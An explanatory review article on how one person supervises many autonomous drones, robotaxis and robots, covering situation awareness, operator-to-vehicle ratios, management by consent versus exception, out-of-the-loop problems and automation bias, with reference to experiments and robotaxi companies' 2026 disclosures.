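# Supervising many autonomous systems at once: situation awareness, operator capacity and ill-informed intervention

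## What it means to supervise many autonomous systems

Supervising autonomous systems means giving goals to systems that mostly run themselves, monitoring them, and stepping in when one needs human help. The systems may be drones, driverless taxis, delivery robots or computer programs. As they come to need less help, the organisations that run them put each supervisor (many sources write "operator") in charge of more of them. The supervisor knows less about each system than a pilot or driver would, but still has to make decisions about it, often at short notice.

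Suppose a supervisor has five surveillance drones in the air. Drone 4 reports an engine temperature above its limit and offers two options, to continue or to return to base. The supervisor has spent the last few minutes looking at data from drone 2. To choose well, the supervisor needs to know where drone 4 is, what its mission is, how long the temperature has been rising and whether another drone could take over. While the supervisor works this out, the other four drones fly unmonitored.

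Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced military drone operators supervise several aircraft at once in a simulated control room. Each aircraft had a form with 13 health readings. The screen showed one form at a time, and the operators compared the numbers with a paper checklist whose acceptable ranges changed with the stage of flight. Checking one aircraft took about five minutes, so checking all five would take about 25. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and said they could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

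### Supervisory control and its five roles

Engineers call this work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), defined it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager needs to be involved.

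In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop by acting, measuring the result and correcting itself without waiting for a person. For example, the supervisor sets a drone's altitude to 300 metres and the autopilot holds it there. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that only translate commands into detailed actions or condense data for a display, without correcting themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. A supervisor can therefore be wrong about whether the machine will detect that an instruction has not had its intended effect.

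Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists them as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

- Planning happens before launch. The supervisor decides which area to photograph, in what order, and when the drone must turn back.
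- Teaching means putting that plan into the machine as waypoints, limits and rules. (The 1984 report has "instructing".)
- Monitoring is watching the flight and making small adjustments, such as a change of altitude, while the automation stays in charge.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency.
- Learning is working out afterwards what to plan differently next time.

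The roles repeat at different speeds. Adjustments within monitoring take moments, an intervention sends the supervisor back to teaching after a longer interval, and lessons reach the planning stage later still. Chen and colleagues note that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions instead of five, with diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The separate step is useful because noticing that something is wrong and finding out what is wrong can take very different amounts of time.

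A supervisor of one drone can go through the roles more or less in turn, but a supervisor of several has to fill more than one role at the same time. Someone who is intervening in drone 4 is also supposed to be monitoring the other four and perhaps planning a new route for one of them. Sheridan and Hennessy noted early on that one supervisor and one computer may serve many lower-level control systems, and that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it at once.

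### Situation awareness, with one vehicle and with ten

A supervisor needs situation awareness to decide well. The standard account, from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The IEEE overview *Situational Awareness* stresses that each level depends on those below it.

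In the earlier example of the survey drone, the supervisor sees at the first level that the battery is at 40 percent, the drone is six kilometres out and the wind has turned. At the second level, the supervisor understands from these facts that the drone will fly home into a headwind and use more power than planned. At the third level, the supervisor foresees that the drone will pass the point of safe return in about four minutes if nobody changes the plan. A supervisor who misses the change in wind at the first level will get the other two levels wrong, however carefully they reason.

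The drone study shows that operators' perception can improve greatly while their understanding stays about the same. Porat and colleagues changed the display so that all five health forms appeared together, with a mark on any value near or outside its limit. The time to check one aircraft fell from five minutes to two, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. Finding the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average with the old display, got no faster. Only five people took part, so the exact times are weak evidence, but the gap between seconds to spot a fault and minutes to find its source is large.

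Now give the supervisor ten drones. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and both start to bind.

A supervisor has to check the drones in turn. If each check takes 30 seconds, what the supervisor knows about any one drone can be almost five minutes out of date, which is longer than the four minutes the drone in the example had left. Alarms help, but only for conditions that somebody thought to set an alarm for.

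Memory is the other limit. The headwind makes sense only to someone who remembers that drone's plan, and ten plans are hard to keep separate. A supervisor returning to drone 7 has to recall what it was doing and why, and may mix in a detail from drone 3. Earlier studies cited by Porat and colleagues found that switching between sources disorients people, lowers their situation awareness, increases their workload, and makes their responses slower and less accurate.

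Projection probably suffers most. A supervisor of ten drones has to predict what each one will do and how some will affect others, as when two will need the same landing pad. A supervisor short of time can still read numbers off a screen, but working out where ten vehicles will be in five minutes is the easiest part to skip.

### Three arrangements behind "one person, N systems"

The ratios people often quote, such as one person to five drones or one to forty cars, come from three quite different arrangements and don't always measure the same thing.

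#### Independent vehicles

Here, as with the five drones, each vehicle has its own task and problems, and the supervisor is always responsible for all of them. N is the number of separate mental pictures that one person has to keep up to date, so every added vehicle adds work even when nothing goes wrong. Researchers call the estimated upper limit on N the fan-out.

Even within this arrangement, the number of systems one person can supervise depends on what the person does. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones with a moderate level of automation. When the operator also managed the missions and cameras, the limit was three, so a manager who used the first figure to assign missions would give the operator five times too many.

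#### A coordinated swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group. For example, the supervisor marks an area to search, and the robots divide it up. N is the number of robots in the group, and in principle the supervisor's workload depends little on it, since the supervisor can give the same command to 20 robots or 200.

The supervisor then tracks the group as a whole, including how much of the area it has covered, whether it is staying together, and whether it is heading the right way. Losing one robot may hardly matter, and the supervisor may never learn of it, but a wrong command reaches every robot at once. *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, a survey by Musić and Hirche, treats the division of control between the person and the robot team as a key research question. If a swarm splits up, or its members turn to the supervisor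 one by one for decisions, it has become a set of independent vehicles, and the supervisor's workload will jump.

#### A pool that answers requests

In the third arrangement, nobody watches any particular vehicle. A group of agents waits for requests from a whole fleet, and whoever is free takes the next one, much as in a call centre. The best-documented example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo's statement *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about every 43 vehicles.

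Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer specific requests from a car's driving system, which may use or reject the advice. No agent was therefore looking after 43 cars, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis. The 3,000 also covers the whole fleet, including cars that were parked or charging.

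The load on a pool of agents depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on the time agents can spend per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company reported over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves an average of at most about 106 seconds per ride, and less if agents are ever idle.

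Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. The ceiling of 106 seconds of agent time per ride supports that, since Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for every ride, which would take far longer to drive remotely. But the ceiling doesn't show that requests are rare, because the same staff could answer five on every ride if a typical request took 20 seconds.

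For the 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and none would disclose it. Without that rate, an outsider cannot judge whether 70 agents are too few or more than enough.

Comparisons across arrangements go wrong for the same reason. Human Progress compares Waymo's ratio with an earlier Chinese rule, since loosened, of roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. The Chinese rule counted vehicles on the road, while Waymo's figure counts vehicles owned, so the gap between three and 43 vehicles per person overstates the difference by an unknown amount. Anyone judging a staffing plan should ask what the remote staff are responsible for between requests before asking about the ratio.

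### Where people do this work today

Uncrewed aircraft have the longest research record. Porat and colleagues trace the military interest in operator-to-aircraft ratios to a US Defense Department roadmap for 2005 to 2030, which called for studying when a single pilot might control several aircraft. Fewer operators mean lower costs and less training. Their own work shifted from single supervisors to teams that share a set of aircraft. Chen and colleagues expected future battlefields to have hundreds of uncrewed vehicles and thought monitoring them would require new methods, including call-centre approaches.

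Driverless taxi services now use the call-centre model on public roads. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before. Waymo has grown quickly since its February statement. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put its fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, and *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reported more than half a million rides a week in November. The staffing figure of 70 dates from February, so dividing the October fleet by it would give a ratio that may never have existed.

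Most remote staff give guidance or approval and leave the driving to the car, but Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take over and drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Driverless cars still meet conditions they handle badly. On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered an active construction closure, Nusca reported.

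Small delivery robots on pavements raise the same questions at lower speed. So does software work in which a developer starts several AI coding agents in parallel and returns to each one when it finishes or gets stuck. Like the supervisor of drone 4, a developer who returns to an agent after an hour has to reconstruct what has happened before making a decision.

### The central problem

A person who flies a drone by hand knows about the headwind because they have been correcting for it. When automation takes over the correcting, the person can look after more drones but no longer learns about conditions like the wind by flying them. Immanuel Barshi, writing on the oversight of critical systems, distinguishes being "in the loop", with direct control of a machine, from being "on the loop", supervising it while staying ready to step in.

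More automation does not remove the difficulty. Chen and colleagues warn that full automation turns monitoring into a vigilance task, a long watch for rare events, which makes complacency and error more likely. Sheridan and Hennessy described a related problem in layered systems, where activity at other levels tends to be hidden from the supervisor. This is efficient while all goes well, but it makes the system's state very hard to assess when something fails and the supervisor has to act.

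Their remedy was to have the computer supply what the contact used to supply. It should give the supervisor the information needed for a decision and no more, in the form easiest to understand, with alerts for conditions that need attention and suggestions for what to do. Much of the later work on supervision takes this approach. It also leaves the supervisor dependent on the computer's assessment of events, even when that assessment is wrong.

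An ill-informed intervention is an approval, veto, instruction or takeover based on a wrong, stale or incomplete picture of the situation. At least one has already occurred with a driverless taxi. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and then passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office asked whether the Waymo agent had been working from outdated information sent by the car, but its report leaves that question open.

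## Deciding which tasks stay with the person

A company that wants one supervisor to oversee more vehicles has to automate some of that supervisor's work. It can automate a whole job, such as steering, or part of one, such as listing the options for a decision. Supervisors lose what they would have learned by doing that work, so the choice of which tasks to automate determines much of what they will know when a vehicle needs help.

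### Three loops, one inside another

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop, navigation, covers following waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop, mission and payload management, covers where to point the camera and what to do about what it finds. Health monitoring runs alongside all three, and operators tend to neglect it when they are busy with anything else.

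An outer loop works only while the loops inside it work. For example, a drone that has stalled cannot follow a route, and one that has lost its route will not photograph its target. Anyone flying by hand therefore has to put flying first and divide their remaining attention between the other loops. Cummings and colleagues link many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, to operators who got these priorities wrong.

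A survey drone's control loops can be automated one at a time, starting with the innermost. Before any are automated, the person pilots the drone by hand, feels the wind, and may notice from a sluggish climb that ice is forming on the wings.

Once an autopilot takes over motion control, the supervisor works in the navigation loop, setting altitudes and waypoints, and no longer sees how much effort the flying takes. The screen shows the same reading whether the autopilot is holding 300 metres easily or is near the limit of its power, so the supervisor may learn of the trouble only when the altitude starts to fall.

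If software also handles navigation, it picks the route while the person manages the mission. The supervisor then sees a line on a map, which doesn't show what other routes the software considered or that a detour around a storm used up the fuel needed for a second pass over the site.

The last step is to hand part of the mission loop to software, for example by letting it choose which images a person should look at. If the software dismisses an object, the supervisor never sees it and has no reason to ask about it.

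Automating more tasks can greatly increase the number of systems one person can supervise. Cummings and colleagues estimated how far earlier simulator studies had automated each loop. Every study had automated motion control. The table gives five of the cases.

| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission and payload | Most vehicles one person controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Person | Person | 1 |
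| Small drones with an autopilot | Machine proposes, person approves | Person | 2 |
| Armed drones | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine offers options or proposes one | 5 |
| Search munitions | Machine alone | Machine proposes, person approves or can veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Machine alone | Machine proposes, person approves | 12 |

The number of vehicles one person can supervise rises most when that person is no longer involved in navigation. The missile operators still approved mission decisions, so the highest number didn't depend on letting the machine act without approval. But these comparisons are rough, because Cummings and colleagues assigned the automation levels after the fact, to studies that used different tasks and definitions of control. Missiles also fly fast and don't come back, which leaves little for a person to do beyond setting goals.

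### Four functions within each job

The loops show which job a person has given up, but a machine can also take over part of a job. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale of how much the machine does. At the bottom the computer offers no help, in the middle it suggests an action and waits for approval, and at the top it decides and acts alone.

A single number on that scale doesn't show how much each part of a task is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers need to look at its parts. They separate four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

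Suppose a drone patrols the fence of a solar farm at night and its heat camera picks up something warm by the wire.

- Acquiring information means getting the picture. A person can steer the camera along the fence, or the drone can scan by itself and zoom in on anything warm.
- Analysing it means working out what the object is. A person can study the image, or software can label it as a person, a fox or an overheating cable and predict where it will go next.
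- Deciding means choosing between carrying on, circling for a closer look and sending a guard. Software can leave the choice open, recommend one option or pick one itself.
- Acting means carrying out the choice. A person can fly the circle and phone the guard, or the drone can do both at a single click.

A company might automate everything except the decision whether to send a guard, and truthfully say that a human makes it. But if the software labels a crouching intruder as a fox and the screen shows only the label, the supervisor will reasonably but wrongly tell the drone to carry on. Showing the heat image beside the label and having the supervisor classify the doubtful objects would take a few more seconds per object, but the supervisor could then catch some of the software's mistakes.

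Setting the level of automation separately for each function has a drawback, because the supervisor must remember which parts the machine will do without being told and may lose track. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Calhoun and others in which people assigned camera tasks to drones and then planned the routes. Participants did better when both tasks had the same level of automation.

### Consent and exception

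Most of the argument about the deciding function is over two arrangements. Under management by consent, the patrol drone proposes sending a guard and waits until the supervisor approves. Under management by exception, it sends the guard after, say, 15 seconds unless the supervisor vetoes it.

Under management by consent, the supervisor has to answer every proposal, so the work grows with the number of drones, and each drone waits while the supervisor deals with another. Under management by exception, the supervisor only has to answer when objecting. But a supervisor who takes the veto seriously still has to read every proposal, now within a time limit, so the reduction in work comes mostly from leaving proposals unread.

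The two differ most when the supervisor misses a message. Under consent nothing happens, so no guard comes even if the intruder was real. Under exception the drone acts without review, which sends a guard out to the fence unnecessarily if the intruder was a fox.

Comparing average losses helps in choosing between consent and exception. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is right, *L* the loss from failing to act on a right one, and *W* the loss from acting on a wrong one. The average loss from a missed message is *p* × *L* under consent and (1 − *p*) × *W* under exception. Exception is therefore the better default when *W*/*L* is smaller than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is right 75 percent of the time, exception is better when *W* is less than three times *L*. If it is right 98 percent of the time, exception is better when *W* is less than 49 times *L*.

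By this test, exception is easy to defend for sending a guard to look at a fence, but much harder to defend for firing a weapon, where a wrong action may kill people on one's own side. Cummings and colleagues accept it for shutting down a reactor that is close to going critical, where delay is the greater danger. The value of *p* must also hold when messages go unanswered, which often happens in the unusual conditions where the machine is least reliable.

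Giving a person a veto does little good if they can't tell in the time available whether to use it. During the Iraq war, the Patriot air defence system operated by exception, firing unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators admitted they lacked training.

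Approval can also become a habit. In a study by Dunlap that Cummings and colleagues review, operators approved or rejected plans for groups of combat drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators came to accept them automatically. Attacks on objects that were not targets increased. This is automation bias, accepting a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, and it occurred even though the plans needed the operators' consent.

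### Ruff's experiments

The best-known direct comparison is *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2004), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It reports two experiments, each with 16 participants. An earlier study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had favoured management by consent over both manual control and management by exception.

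In the first experiment, each participant supervised two or four simulated drones in eight 16-minute missions. Software marked suspected targets in the drones' images, and the participant corrected the marks and accepted or rejected each image. Missions with two drones had 34 images, and missions with four had 66. Participants also judged 16 proposed route changes, responded to two unidentified aircraft and watched a status light.

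Under management by exception, the software processed an image by itself after 40 seconds and carried out a route change after 15. Ruff and colleagues also varied the software's reliability. It was right 75 percent of the time on both tasks for one group, and on 98 percent of images and all route changes for the other.

With four drones, participants worked more slowly, left more decisions to the timer and let the drones spend longer in threat zones. With the less reliable software, they processed fewer images, made more errors and trusted the system less. Results did not differ consistently between consent and exception. Participants took about 12 seconds per image under both, so the 40-second timer seldom ran out and the two arrangements were nearly the same in practice.

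The second experiment shortened the time limits. Everyone supervised four drones in four missions, with limits of 15 or 40 seconds for images and 10 or 15 seconds for route changes. The route decision was also harder and required some arithmetic with fuel levels. Under management by exception, participants processed images faster with the shorter limits but rated the work as harder and more demanding. They still answered most proposals themselves. The software processed 12.4 percent of images on its own with the short limit and 1 percent with the long one.

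This arrangement was meant to reduce workload but seems to have added to it. Ruff and colleagues suggest that participants hurried because they knew the system might carry out a wrong action if they didn't answer in time. They also note that people might rely on the timer more in longer sessions, as their attention fades. The missions lasted 16 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave hours into a shift.

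Cummings and colleagues cite the 2002 and 2004 papers by Ruff's team together as showing that consent is superior, though the 2004 experiments found no such general advantage. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, more accurately report that one study favored consent and a later one found no difference. They also object that Ruff's team didn't separate automation levels by control loop, which makes it hard to say what kind of help freed the participants' attention. In their own simulation of four strike drones, operators working by exception showed signs of automation bias.

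If all 12 seconds per image were hands-on work, 66 images would take about 13 of the 16 minutes. That would nearly fill the operator's time before any route changes or unidentified aircraft, which suggests why consent becomes hard to sustain much beyond four drones when each one keeps requiring small decisions.

### Advice and direct driving

Driverless vehicle companies also divide tasks between the vehicle and remote staff, and seven of them described how in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox limit their remote staff to giving advice, except when Waymo's staff use one tool reserved for emergencies. Tesla also allows its remote staff to drive the vehicle directly as a last resort.

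In remote assistance, the person does not control the vehicle's motion. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that nobody can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of Aurora's driverless trucks. Staff suggest what to do, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

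In a typical exchange described in Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and goes ahead only if the way is clear. This is management by consent, with the car's check added after the agent's decision.

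According to Waymo's letter, a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. A late answer therefore usually does no harm, but agents spend some of their time on requests the car has already resolved.

Tesla's remote operators have more authority. They can change a car's path, order a short nudge forwards or backwards and, when everything else has failed, drive the car themselves. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and must then stay within the 10 mile per hour cap. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

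Waymo has a narrower tool for a similar problem. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

The low speed limits make sense because a remote driver sees delayed video. Waymo gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres. With that delay on both the video and the brake command, a car would travel 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour, or almost nine metres at 65, before a remote driver's braking could take effect, not counting the driver's reaction time. An adviser doesn't need to react that fast, because the car does its own braking.

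A car can reject a remote agent's guidance only when it can detect the problem, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. Zoox's letter says its vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent's picture of the scene is out of date. But a car often requests help because it can't interpret the scene, and then it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The Waymo car that passed the school bus had accepted incorrect information from a remote agent.

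As the vehicles improve, the questions change too. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. Its agents presumably now see a more mixed and less familiar set of problems.

### How much work to leave with the supervisor

A designer could respond by giving the supervisor more to do, because people who only watch automation tend to intervene later and less well when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A supervisor who chose a drone's route knows why it bends north and will notice if the reason no longer applies. In Ruff's 2002 study, trust in the system held up better when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions, and ratings of situation awareness were highest under management by consent.

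The argument against leaving tasks with the person to keep them informed is that every such task takes attention from the other vehicles. Cummings and colleagues warn that requiring consent before the automation acts can overload a supervisor of several drones, and they cite experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose. A supervisor can also be busy without being well informed. Someone who has just approved 66 images knows about the images but may have no idea how much fuel is left.

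The better approach is probably to choose tasks by what the supervisor learns from doing them. For each decision that stays with the supervisor, the designer can list the facts it depends on and identify which remaining tasks would supply them. At the solar farm, the decision to send a guard depends on what the object is and where it is heading. The supervisor learns both by classifying doubtful images. Software can approve the waypoints along the fence, because approving them would not give the supervisor either fact.

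This works for a few drones that seldom find anything. With 15 drones and frequent alerts, the supervisor won't have time to look closely at each object. The designer then has to either put the missing facts on the screen in a form the supervisor can understand in seconds, hire more supervisors, or let the machine decide and accept responsibility for its mistakes.

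## How a supervisor loses track of each system

Supervisors can lose track of their vehicles during a shift even when tasks are divided sensibly. Sometimes too much happens for one person to follow, and sometimes so little happens that the supervisor stops looking closely or trusts the software enough not to check it. Distance makes this worse because a supervisor in a control room can't feel or hear what a driver would.

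### One hard problem at a time

People can glance at several displays in a few seconds, but working out why a vehicle is in trouble takes their full attention. In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) treat this limit as a planning problem. Three driverless cars follow the same route through a city and must keep moving. They can't handle roundabouts, so a supervisor, who can drive only one car at a time, drives each one through by remote control. The problem is to find how far apart the cars must travel so that no two are ever in roundabouts at the same time.

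A supervisor can space two cars easily, but adding a third makes this much harder. If other traffic can shorten the gaps between the cars, no spacing is safe, and the supervisor has to send them through the city one at a time. The difficulty mostly disappears if a car can pull over before a roundabout and wait until the supervisor is free. One person can therefore share attention much more easily between vehicles that can stop safely than between vehicles that can't, such as most aircraft.

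Switching between vehicles also takes time. Nickerson and Skiena assume that the supervisor's attention must start to build up shortly before a car reaches the roundabout.

Clean measurements of this effect are hard to find for vehicles. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) provides the closest. In its first experiment, 16 young adults each supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the air, answered radio calls, and told the ground vehicle to continue or take another route whenever it stopped.

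When there were many targets to identify, participants took an average of 3.8 seconds to deal with a stopped vehicle if most of the radio calls were for them, and 5.9 seconds if only 4 of the 20 calls were for them and they had to listen harder. The instruction was a choice between two buttons. The extra two seconds include the effects of both listening while working and switching, so they are only a rough guide to either.

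A supervisor who is losing track of the vehicles may be slow to answer easy requests while a hard one is unresolved, or may give one vehicle an instruction that would have been right for another. Control room managers can watch for both signs.

### Changes that go unseen

Movement normally catches the eye, but if something else flashes or moves at the same moment, people often fail to notice a change in plain view. Psychologists call this change blindness. A supervisor looking at another window misses the movement, and afterwards the screen shows only the new state, which may look normal.

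Parasuraman's team tested this by moving an icon on the map by two grid squares, eight times in each mission. The icon marked a target the participant had already identified. Participants knew this could happen and only had to press the space bar when they saw it. They noticed 35 percent of the moves that came while they were working with the aircraft and 13 percent of those that came when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed.

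An alert that draws attention to one vehicle makes changes to the others easier to miss. The experiment can't show whether the flash or the request caused this, because the flash always came with a request from the ground vehicle, but supervisors usually get the two together anyway.

An earlier study by Durlach, which Parasuraman and colleagues cite, better isolates the effect of visual distraction. Participants watching a military map display noticed 79 percent of changes in an icon's position, but 37 percent when a window closed at the same moment.

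Participants also missed more when their workload was higher. They saw 42 percent of the moves that came without a flash when they had 10 targets to identify from the air, and 28 percent when they had 20. In each mission, they also answered four yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether there were enemy troops in a given sector. They averaged 2.67 correct answers, compared with the two expected from guessing. The missions were short and involved only two vehicles.

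Some vehicles are more likely to go unwatched than others. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, list four things that predict where people supervising robots will look: how much an area stands out, how likely something is to happen there, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort looking takes. By this account, a robot that has behaved well all morning and sits in a far corner of the screen will get few looks, even if a fault there would be serious. Zhou and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots and found that viewing patterns also varied from person to person.

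Missed changes are hard for an observer to detect because supervisors can't report what they didn't notice. Observers tend to discover them later, when a supervisor is surprised by a vehicle's position or gives an instruction that would have made sense a few minutes earlier. Comparing the time of each logged change with the time of the supervisor's first response to it would reveal some of the others.

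### Out of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why people who watch automation struggle to take over from it. The examples come mainly from industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, partly because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

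Hands-on skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly and in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again, and takes over only when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

Supervisors also gradually forget how the system behaves, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that many supervisors of the time relied on what they had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Classroom teaching was a poor substitute, since people understand and remember little of it without practice.

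The supervisor also lacks a current picture of the process. A manual operator keeps in mind readings, predictions and decisions already made, such as which tank will fill next and what to do about it. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. A supervisor who suddenly has to act on an automated plant doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

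Automation can hide a developing fault, as an autopilot does when it is near the limit of its power. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor what they control for unusual changes.

Most of this is argued from industrial experience, but Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's advice, and the system then failed. After the failure, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, and both depended on how much control the participants had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Participants who left the choices to the system saw the information but did not have to work with it.

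Better awareness doesn't guarantee a good recovery, though. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 participants recovered less well from failures if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Yet their situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, perhaps because they had more time to look around. Practice at the task seems to matter separately from situation awareness.

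The first minute after a takeover is the best time to check whether the supervisor had lost track of the vehicle. A long pause, a basic question about what the vehicle was doing, or a correction immediately followed by its opposite suggests that they had.

### Long quiet watches

Even a skilled and well-informed supervisor has trouble watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. In studies by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. Bainbridge concludes from such work that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention to a display like this for more than about half an hour.

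Adding an alarm, the usual answer, still leaves somebody to notice when the alarm isn't working, and people are no better at watching a quiet alarm system than at watching quiet vehicles. Requiring the supervisor to keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Monitoring alone can make a job both dull and highly responsible, with no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

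The half-hour limit concerns displays on which very little happens, so it should not be applied to a supervisor who receives a request every two minutes. Research on partly automated cars, where the driver has to keep watching the road, gives less consistent results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that the driver's mental workload was poorly suited to the task in some studies and about the same as in manual driving in others.

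Such lapses should become more common as a quiet watch goes on and less common after a break. An organisation can check this by plotting missed or late responses against the time since the supervisor last had to do something. If most follow long idle periods, adding staff is unlikely to help.

### Software that is usually right

A supervisor who has checked a machine's output a hundred times and found it right each time has good reason to check less carefully, but then tends to miss the few outputs that are wrong. Researchers call this reduced checking complacency, although it can be a reasonable use of limited time.

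*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that shows the effect. In a simulated battle, participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to the participant. The other versions ranked all the pairings, offered the best three, or recommended one.

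When the software was right, participants made more accurate decisions, and the benefit was greatest when it recommended a single option. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all the versions that gave recommendations, but not with the plain list, which left participants to compare the options themselves. The fall was larger when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Participants apparently relied more on the better software and so were less prepared for its mistakes.

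#### The lumberjack effect

A meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, and found a similar trade-off. With more automation, people did better at routine work and found it easier, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and they summarise the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

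The strength of the trade-off varied. The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The correlation averaged +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a breakdown. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

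The harm after a breakdown looked greatest when software went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation there was −0.90, but it seems to come from only two experiments. It fits Rovira's result but is weak evidence for a general rule.
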